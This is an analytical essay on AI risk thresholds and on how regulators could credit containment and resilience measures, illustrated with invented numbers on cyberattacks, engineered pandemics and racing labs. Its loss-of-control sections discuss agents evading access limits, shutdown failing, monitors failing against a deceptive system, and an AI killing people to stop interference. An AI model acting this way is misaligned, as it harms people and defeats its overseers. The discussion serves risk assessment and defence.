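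Koessler and colleagues propose limits on risk itself, which they call risk thresholds. In one of their examples, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing some amount *X* of economic damage by more than *Y* percentage points. Regulators in other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

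Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. To connect the two, a company would model how a capability could lead to harm and look for the capability level at which the risk becomes too high with a given set of safeguards. The EU code, published a year later, has a similar structure, since it requires risk estimates but lets companies base their tiers on capabilities alone.

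In principle, damage limitation can earn credit this way, because a company could justify a higher capability threshold if better defences keep the estimated risk below the limit. But the credit depends on how the company defines severity. Koessler and colleagues would allow a limit on the chance of a harmful event, such as a criminal acquiring a biological weapon, as well as a limit on deaths or economic damage. Vaccines would earn no credit under the first kind of limit, because they don't lower the chance that someone acquires a weapon.

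A limit on the chance of one amount of damage also has the same cliff as the California definition, wherever *X* is. Several limits would make it less steep. The limits below are invented, and the last column assumes that measures A and B don't interfere with each other:

| Damage over ten years | Highest chance allowed | No measure | Measure A | Measure B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
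| More than 10,000 deaths | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| More than 1 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| More than 5 million deaths | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |

With neither measure, the last two limits are not met. Measure A meets the limit for 1 million deaths, measure B meets the limit for 5 million, and only the two together meet all four. A regulator who used this table would see what each measure contributes, but someone would have to estimate four probabilities instead of one.

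Caputo and colleagues also want limits that reflect both likelihood and severity. Their memo came out of an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It recommends that developers sort AI systems into risk tiers by expected harm, with safeguards specified in advance for each tier. It also recommends repeating this process from before a model's training until after its release.

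For quantifiable risks, Caputo and colleagues want models that show how each safeguard reduces risk, including whether it lowers the likelihood or the severity of harm. In their example, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance, and might also accept an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm. A measure that made the serious harm relatively insignificant would make the risk acceptable, even if the chance stayed at 5%.

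Tiers based on expected harm also have cutoffs, so a measure's credit depends on where they are set. In the running example, measure A and measure B each reduce expected deaths from 10,990 to 5,495. Either would move the example into a lower tier if the boundary were 10,000 expected deaths, but neither would be enough alone if it were 5,000. A boundary based on expected harm still treats the two measures alike, unlike one based on 50 casualties.

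The memo is cautious about how much can be quantified. Cybersecurity looks promising because it has established methods and many reported incidents, and because small attacks will probably come before large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. For risks like that, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario in the top tier and partial versions lower down. A measure that stopped a disaster halfway could then get some credit without a precise estimate of the death toll. Where scenarios don't work either, they would use capabilities instead.

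*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, while AI relied mainly on companies regulating themselves. The state laws have since made some of this self-regulation compulsory, but they still let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision.

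### Credit for resilience that others pay for

A regulator who limits expected harm also has to decide whose measures count toward the limit. Suppose a company's model creates a 0.1% chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 1 million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the regulator's limit is 600. If the government then buys vaccines that would halve the death toll, expected deaths fall to 500 and the company meets the limit without doing anything.

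There is a good argument for accepting this. The figure of 500 expected deaths is correct, and a regulator who insisted on 1,000 would be deciding about a world without vaccines. The model's benefits might justify 500 expected deaths but not 1,000.

The argument is weaker when many companies rely on the same vaccines. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies together. If 12 companies each have a model like this one and all take credit for the vaccines, total expected deaths are 6,000 a year. If the regulator ignores the vaccines, each company must get down to 600 without them, and the vaccines then halve what remains, for a total of 3,600. The regulator could get the same result by counting the vaccines and lowering the limit to 300. The regulator can therefore include public resilience in the estimate if it sets the limit with that in mind.

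Public resilience can also disappear. A later government might let the vaccines expire, and the company couldn't stop it. Under the EU code, a company has to describe the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. A company that relies on a public stockpile should list the loss of the stockpile as one of those conditions.

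Companies have a stronger claim to credit for resilience that they pay for themselves. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people even with the vaccines, and the company funds an early-warning system that cuts the toll to 400,000. Expected deaths from its model fall from 500 to 400 a year, and the company should get credit for that reduction. Otherwise it would have no regulatory reason to fund the system. Advice to policymakers, such as Anthropic plans to give, is harder to credit because it saves lives only if a government acts on it.

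The warning system would also help in epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. If such an epidemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and the same death toll, the system prevents another 1,000 expected deaths a year. The company could argue that it saves far more people than its model puts at risk. A regulator could welcome the system and still refuse to subtract those 1,000 deaths from the 400, because the people the system protects may not be the people the model endangers.

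## How much damage could containment and resilience prevent?

Before a regulator can credit a company for an early-warning system, someone has to estimate how many lives it would save. Nobody has good estimates for most damage-limiting measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and took its examples from risks that don't involve AI. It describes procedures for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature, and software for detecting AI-generated content as much less so.

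### Cyberattack

The best evidence comes from software flaws, because people can find them, fix them and sometimes prove that none of a certain kind remain. Fixing a flaw counts as limiting damage if the central event is an attempted attack.

AI systems already help defenders find software flaws. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that works with little supervision, looks for flaws that a program's makers don't know about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in 2025 it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one.

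Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which finding flaws one at a time can never do. Engineers state a property that the program should have and write a mathematical proof that the program has it, and a computer checks every step. This used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a faster way. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its AI model Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years, and sometimes had to patch the code before it could prove anything. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a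 Google project that runs software on many unusual inputs to find crashes. A proof covers every input up to a stated size, including those that such testing never tries.

The guarantees for the "123 secure libraries" cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, but such a program could still send a password to the wrong person.

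Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, published on a verification company's blog, that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They describe an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but the exercise didn't establish that the code was correct.

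*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk choices for verification. It also recommends combining verification with other measures that work on larger programs and deliver results sooner.

None of this gives an assessor a percentage by which damage would fall, and the number of flaws removed is a poor substitute. Suppose a hospital's network depends on 50 pieces of software, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw that would let an attacker in. The attacker can test all 50 and needs only one flaw:

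| Pieces proved safe | Expected number of flaws | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 45 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Proving half of the software safe halves the number of flaws but hardly slows this attacker. The last five proofs hinder the attacker far more than the first 25. A less patient attacker, who tried only one piece at random, would get in half as often after 25 proofs.

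Dividing the network limits damage even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker used. If the hospital splits its network into ten equal parts, a break-in should reach only 10% of it. But if there is a 20% chance that the divisions fail and the attacker reaches everything, the average reach is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%. The hospital should therefore count a 72% cut in damage rather than 90%.

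AI helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody knows which side will gain more. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are fairly optimistic in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They point out that automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws in computer systems on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders gained more from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems. But they concede that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

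### Engineered pandemics

The models of AI-enabled bioterrorism have obvious places to include early detection, protective equipment and vaccines, but an assessor still has to estimate the size of each effect. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what that estimate depends on.

Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, the total number of infections doubles every 5 days, and on day 90 a vaccination campaign stops all further spread. The total has doubled 18 times by then, to about 26 million. If 1% of those people die, the attack kills about 262,000. The table shows how that toll changes:

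| Change to the response | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 million | 262,000 |
| The spread stops 15 days earlier | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
| Masks slow the doubling time from 5 days to 6 | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
| Drugs halve the share of patients who die | 26.2 million | 131,000 |
| All three | 0.58 million | 2,900 |

Speed matters a great deal here because the harm grows exponentially. Measure B cuts a death toll of 10 million to 4.505 million. In an epidemic that doubles every 5 days, stopping the spread only about 6 days earlier would achieve the same reduction.

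The same arithmetic makes the estimate sensitive to errors in timing. If an assessor is wrong by 5 days about when the response will work, their estimate of deaths will be off by a factor of two. The error could easily be larger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a disease with a long incubation period spreads further before anyone recognises the danger, so a detection network that does well against a fast-acting virus may do much worse against a slow one.

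The measures also depend on each other. Detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier saves nobody if officials spend those 15 days deciding what to do, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want governments to have plans they can carry out immediately. Slowing the spread helps most when something else will eventually stop it. If the masks run out a month before the vaccine arrives, many of the people they protected will be infected anyway. An assessor who credited the mask stockpile with saving 229,000 lives would be counting lives that also depended on the vaccine.

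AI could raise or lower these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines and help detect outbreaks. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

### Loss of control

No AI system acting against human control has yet caused a catastrophe that assessors could learn from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that case studies of smaller AI incidents have improved understanding of incident response, but acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult.

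Assessors can still reason about which measures should remain effective. Suppose a failing AI agent has access to 1,000 customer accounts and damages 10 of them a minute. If staff take an hour to shut it down, it damages 600. The company could cut this to 100 by giving the agent access to only 100 accounts, or by training staff to shut it down within 10 minutes.

These two measures score the same only if the company is right about the agent's speed. If the agent damages 100 accounts a minute, it damages all 1,000 before staff can act, while the limit on its access still holds the damage to 100. An auditor can also check a list of permissions before anything goes wrong, but not how well staff will respond under pressure. However, the agent might find a way round the limit on its access.

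Shutdown may also be harder than the example suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an off switch may not be enough because a system can run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may not detect the problem in time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to make sure that a disaster can't disable the response to it, for example by not keeping the plan for a power cut on computers. Responders to an AI incident would similarly want a way to communicate that the AI system can't read or block.

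Some losses of control might happen so gradually that nobody would ever try to shut the AI down. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee the important ones. They suggest that rules requiring human approval could slow this down, and that government agencies could remedy it by removing harmful AI decision-makers from powerful roles, much as competition authorities break up companies. They offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work, so an assessor can't take an estimate of their effectiveness from the paper.

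### The case for putting resilience first

Weak evidence about resilience hasn't stopped people from arguing that it should come first, partly because they expect prevention to get weaker.

Bernardi and colleagues start their argument from the falling cost of AI. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from models they can download. Models also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company gave researchers access to it.

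Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous capability escape. The yearly chance of at least one escape is then 2% with one developer and about 44% with 29, but a vaccine works equally well in both cases.

Adaptation also doesn't reduce the benefits of AI. Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to terrorists, but also to scientists trying to cure diseases. Even so, Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes resilience as an extra layer of defence.

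Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They oppose most "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on downloadable models. Such limits fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, and a government that has relied on them will have neglected its other defences.

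Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model to base it on. They therefore want policies that help whichever forecast turns out to be right, such as early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government.

This is a good reason to like measures that work against many threats, but it also makes them hard to score. An assessor who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can't calculate the expected deaths that a stockpile would prevent, but could still estimate how many people it would save in a given epidemic.

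The dispute is also less about severity than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience to include making harm less likely after a shock such as the theft of a model. Several of their proposals for biology, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, are preventive and would belong with measure A. Someone could accept the whole case against nonproliferation and still prefer prevention to measure B.

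A simpler argument for resilience is that people have spent little on it, so cheap improvements may remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in British government grants, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that money is for a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience.

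The low spending also suggests that planned resilience measures may never be built. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US government is not good at, whereas a president can act alone to restrict AI companies. An assessor should give credit for a stockpile that a country already has, and very little for one that appears only in a strategy document. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) addresses part of this measurement problem by extending an existing framework for assessing society's capacity so that it covers AI agents.

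*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because it would be too dangerous for a country to slow its own defences while its enemies are rapidly improving their weapons.

### Adversaries who adapt

The main objection to relying on resilience is that most experience with it comes from hazards that, unlike an adversary, don't look for weak points.

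Suppose a country stocks vaccines against eight of the ten viruses that could cause a terrible epidemic. If natural outbreaks are equally likely to involve any of the ten, the stockpile helps in 80% of them. But an attacker who knows what is in the stockpile will choose one of the other two viruses, so the vaccines won't help. An assessor could therefore learn almost nothing about how the stockpile would perform in this attack from its record of success against natural outbreaks.

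The stockpile may still deserve some credit. If the two remaining viruses are only half as deadly as the one the attacker would have chosen, the stockpile has halved the death toll even if no dose is used. Masks and clean indoor air are harder for an attacker to get around than a vaccine, because they work against many airborne viruses.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same idea to extinction. After an asteroid strike, people might survive because they happened to be on a submarine or in a remote community with stored food. They use the term "agency risk" for a danger in which an agent deliberately tries to reach everybody, and their examples include an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such an agent could anticipate survival plans and act against them, so a shelter that would protect people very well from an asteroid might fail because the agent knows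 where it is.

There may also be fewer chances to respond than in an epidemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think an AI system that suddenly improved itself might become a global danger in one or a few large steps. Blocking a single step would then be very valuable, but responders would have to know in advance which one.

How much this objection matters depends on how capable the adversary is. A small group of criminals can get around one vaccine but probably can't defeat a whole public health system. An AI system far more capable than its developers believed might defeat many defences, including those meant to prevent it from causing harm at all.

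### When one cause defeats both measures

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single event that disables several protections at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where one tsunami reached and disabled both the emergency generators and the backup batteries.

Ignoring common causes of failure can make a set of safeguards look far more reliable than they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that five safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time will all fail together only once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent.

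Suppose prevention and containment each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI system is far more capable than anyone assumed, in which case it defeats both. In Sakharov's notation, the chance that both barriers fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

where $q_{cc}$ is the chance of the common cause, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that each barrier fails when the common cause is absent.

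To keep each barrier's overall failure rate at 10%, $q_1$ and $q_2$ must be lower than before. The common cause accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points, and the other 5 come from the remaining 95% of cases, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both 5/95, or about 5.3%. The chance that both barriers fail is then 5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 5.3%.

That is more than five times the answer for independent failures, although each barrier's own record is exactly the same. The table shows how quickly the answer changes with the common cause:

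| Chance that the system is far more capable than assumed | Both barriers fail | Containment fails, given that prevention has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% |

The credit containment deserves depends on the right-hand column, because containment makes no difference when prevention works. With a 5% chance of the common cause, containment stops about 47% of the failures that reach it, but an assessor who used its overall record would claim 90%.

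This is because a failure of prevention is evidence that the system is far more capable than assumed. The chance of that is 5% before anything goes wrong and 50% once prevention has failed, since such systems account for half of all failures of prevention.

The common cause also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the rate at which containment fails for ordinary reasons would lower the chance that both barriers fail only from 5.3% to 5.1%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.8%. Better tests of what a system can do might therefore reduce this chance more than stronger containment would.

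Nobody knows the chance of a common cause for AI, but there are reasons to think it isn't small. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Researchers later repeated the experiment with 48 versions from five AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure.

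*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model judging others favours those that resemble it. A company that uses one AI model to write code, a second to monitor it and a third to attack it may therefore have much less protection than three independent barriers would provide.

Public resilience has an advantage here because a vaccine still works if an AI system is better at deception than its developers thought, whereas software that monitors the system might not. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery can share a weakness, because they may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a vaccine factory is little help if the attack has also brought down the power grid it needs.

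Sakharov recommends that particle accelerators have barriers that differ in what they measure, how they act and where they get their power. He also points out that a very reliable barrier may add little if it shares its main weakness with an existing one. An AI developer could follow this advice by backing up an AI monitor with a physical limit on what the system is connected to.

Tests of a damage-limiting measure can miss the common cause. In the running example, measure A leaves 5,495 expected deaths, and measure B should prevent half of those if it works as described. But suppose engineers have tested B only on the kinds of incident that A already stops, and B does nothing in the incidents that get past A. B would pass every test, but adding it to A would save nobody. To discover this, the engineers would have to switch prevention off and test B against the most capable attacker they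 could find.

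## Can limiting damage make a catastrophe more likely?

A developer who thinks society can cope with an accident may take more risks, so even a damage-limiting measure that passes every test could make an accident more likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a related worry when it told its staff not to let a containment target discourage accident prevention. The running example assumes that measure B makes nobody more careless, and most arguments for damage limitation assume something similar. Bernardi and colleagues, for instance, analyse adaptation while "holding fixed" which capabilities developers build and how those capabilities spread.

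Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, use "risk compensation" for extra risk-taking by people whose actions have become less likely to cause harm, and "moral hazard" for extra risk-taking by people who can shift the harm to someone else. Damage limitation can cause both. For example, a public vaccine stockpile makes an AI company's mistakes less deadly, and the public pays for the stockpile.

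Protection doesn't always make people careless. Courbage and colleagues report Ehrlich and Becker's finding that people with market insurance spend less on self-insurance, but may spend more on reducing the chance of a loss than they would without insurance. One reason is that an insurer can charge careful customers less. An AI company lacks that incentive because it pays nothing extra for the vaccine stockpile however careless it is.

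### How many extra incidents would cancel the gain?

If a measure removes a share *s* of the expected loss from each incident, the number of incidents can multiply by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

before the gain is gone. A measure that removes 10% of the loss can absorb only 11% more incidents, while one that removes 90% can absorb ten times as many.

Measure B halves expected deaths, so if the chance of an incident doubled from 10% to 20%, expected deaths would return to 10,990. The chance of more than 1 million deaths would also double, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the chance of more than 5 million would still be zero.

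This calculation assumes that every kind of incident becomes more common by the same proportion. If only the worst incident became more likely, its probability would have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.22% to cancel measure B's benefit. If only small incidents became more common, it would take more than five extra incidents per decade to offset the 5,495 lives that B saves on average.

The break-even point also depends on the harm scale. If harm is measured as the square of deaths, incidents could become nearly five times as common before B did more harm than good. If it is measured as the square root of deaths, incidents could become only about 13% more common.

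People respond to the protection they think they have, which may be more than they actually have. Suppose they believe a measure halves the loss from each incident, and so cause 50% more incidents. The expected loss still falls by 25% if they are right, but it rises by 20% if the measure removes only 20% of the loss from each incident. People could easily overestimate the protection from a measure that fails when prevention fails.

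### Cars and levees

The best-known evidence comes from cars. In the 1960s, the US government required car makers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields and dual braking systems, according to Econlib. All of these except the brakes limit damage once a crash has started. A 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found no reduction in deaths.

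In a later piece for Chicago Booth, Peltzman recalled that the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers who died didn't change. That result would be complete compensation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes the claim as an offset in which more deaths among people outside cars cancel the benefit to people inside them. An AI company that took more risks because its own staff and customers were well protected could shift harm to other people in the same way.

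Later studies mostly found much less compensation:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the direct benefit of the safety devices seemed to swamp it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.
- Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts reduce total deaths, though by significantly less than the US road safety agency's estimate. They found no significant support for the idea that belts make people drive more dangerously.

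The question isn't completely settled. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found some offsetting, but those tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks. Peltzman now says he would ask an undergraduate to redo his 1975 research if she handed it in as a term paper.

Compensation seems to be much larger in motor racing. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the evidence from NASCAR, the American stock car series, as especially strong. The essay suggests that this is because going slightly faster makes a racing driver much more likely to win, whereas an ordinary driver gains little from speeding. AI developers competing to be first are more like the racing driver.

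Preventive measures like measure A can also lose some of their benefit, because people's response to them can increase the damage. A levee makes floods less likely, but *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* describes how it also attracts people and expensive buildings to the land behind it and can make residents complacent. A flood that does get through can then do more damage.

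*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees increased the rate of home building by more than 50%, an effect that lasted for decades but weakened over time. An increase of that size needn't cancel a levee's benefit. In a town of 1,000 homes, builders might add 30 homes a year behind a new levee instead of 20, so that after 20 years the town has 1,600 homes instead of 1,400. If the levee halves the chance of a flood and the damage per home stays the same, expected damage is then 43% lower than without the levee, compared with 50% lower if the levee had led to no extra building.

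UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one district of the Mississippi River system prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

### How it could happen with AI

An AI company might release a model sooner because the damage it could do seems limited. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that something like this may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The method makes models more reliable, so companies may have become comfortable releasing more capable ones.

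The essay models a single AI lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let *C* be the system's capability, *S* the amount of safety work already done, and *k* how much worse a catastrophe would be for the lab than having no AI. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$, and the lab maximises

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no risky deployment if *k* is greater than *S*. If the lab does deploy and *k* is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab takes on enough extra risk to outweigh the added safety.

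The essay changes *S*, but we can represent damage limitation by lowering *k* and keeping *S* at 10:

| Severity for the lab (*k*) | Capability deployed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 4 | 33% | 1.98 |
| 3 | 7 | 50% | 1.51 |
| 1 | 9 | 59% | 0.59 |

Cutting the severity from 9 to 6 more than triples the chance of a catastrophe and more than doubles the expected harm. Cutting it from 6 to 3 raises the chance by only about half, so the expected harm falls. Limiting damage backfires here when it makes a very cautious lab less cautious, whereas a lab that was already taking large risks has less caution to lose.

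These results depend on the strong assumptions that the lab can always gain more by deploying a more capable system, knows the risk, and cares about the harm. If the lab is already going as fast as it can, damage limitation can't speed it up. One commenter on the essay thought this was true of AI developers, because they weren't holding back much. The author largely agreed but expected that to change. It may be changing now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies supported slowing the development of AI capabilities.

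The essay concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, partly because people take time to respond. Until they do, a safety improvement has its full effect.

### Racing against a rival

Stafford and colleagues model two rival countries that each want to be first to use a powerful technology. Each country can use the most powerful version available, use a safer but weaker one, or wait and learn more. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, called enmity. The researchers assume *e* is below 1, so both countries would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

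In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one country starts ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, both countries use it. If the chance is above about 20%, they can both hold back until the country that is behind catches up, and then use a safer version. Making the technology somewhat safer can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, by tempting the countries to use it.

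A milder disaster also changes the incentives of the competitors in a race. If losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, a measure that halves the harm from a disaster makes losing 60% as bad. This is equivalent to raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect on it. So in their model, damage limitation can't make a disaster less likely, though it could still reduce the expected harm.

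Fudenberg and Koh reach a more mixed result for two companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. If either company's technology gets ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest version, the disaster has a constant hazard rate *λ* whenever the technology is ahead of safety:

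| Hazard rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not keeping pace with safety |
| *λ* between the two limits | Either |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing |

An outcome is stable here if neither company would gain by changing its behaviour alone. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard rate of 1.2 rules out a permanent race. If a damage-limiting measure let both companies carry on unharmed after half of all disasters, they would behave as if the rate were 0.6, and a permanent race could be stable. If it let them carry on after two thirds of disasters, they would behave as if the rate were 0.4, and they couldn't sustain a safe pace.

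But vaccines that saved millions of lives without saving the companies' profits wouldn't change these incentives. Fudenberg and Koh also allow "safety" to include how well prepared institutions are. If better preparation raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and even a hazard rate of 0.6 would rule out a permanent race. So resilience can encourage restraint if it makes the technology safe to use sooner, but it can encourage racing if it mainly protects the companies from a disaster's consequences.

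Governments may also tolerate a race because they think society can absorb the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that each lab uses for capability research, development takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. By the break-even rule, a government that allowed the race would need measures that prevented about 95% of the harm to do as well as the common limit.

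The 75% is an assumption, not an estimate of the real risk. The labs in Gan's model care about a catastrophe only because they would lose what they have at stake. Gan finds that most of the extra danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment that also points to competition as a cause of unsafe choices. If developers react mostly to their rivals, the prospect of a milder catastrophe may not change their behaviour much. A binding limit on every lab's speed would remove most of the remaining worry, because labs couldn't respond to better protection by going faster.

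### When the protection causes the incident

Some protective measures directly cause incidents, even if nobody becomes more careless. In November 2026 a string of technology outages hit companies and US government agencies. An Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), links some glitches to the rush to patch flaws that AI tools had found. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said patching had caused some systems at the National Security Agency to "not come back up" as expected.

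Security experts quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) think rushed patches were a major factor in the outages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Engineers often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing, in software that many other programs depend on. Patching probably didn't cause all the outages, though. US officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

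Patching may be well worth doing even though an assessor who counted only incidents would conclude that it makes things worse. If 100 patches each cause an hour's outage, the network is down for 100 hours in total. An attack that shut down the same network for 30 days would cause 720 hours of downtime, so the patches reduce expected downtime if they cut the chance of that attack by more than about 14 percentage points.

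Defenders could avoid some outages by choosing what to patch first. The Straits Times reports that of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, experts knew of only 1,363 that attackers had exploited. But waiting to see which ones attackers use is dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers are using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, and then exploit it.

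### Learning from incidents that people survive

Damage limitation can also make later catastrophes less likely. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He argued that societies rely too much on anticipation when they can't predict what will go wrong. People learn much of what they know about safety through trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors.

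This argument is strongest for small, frequent failures. If an AI company has 20 minor failures a year, and fixing the cause of each removes 2% of the remaining risk, the risk falls by a third in a year. Containment that keeps those failures minor lets the company learn from them without serious harm.

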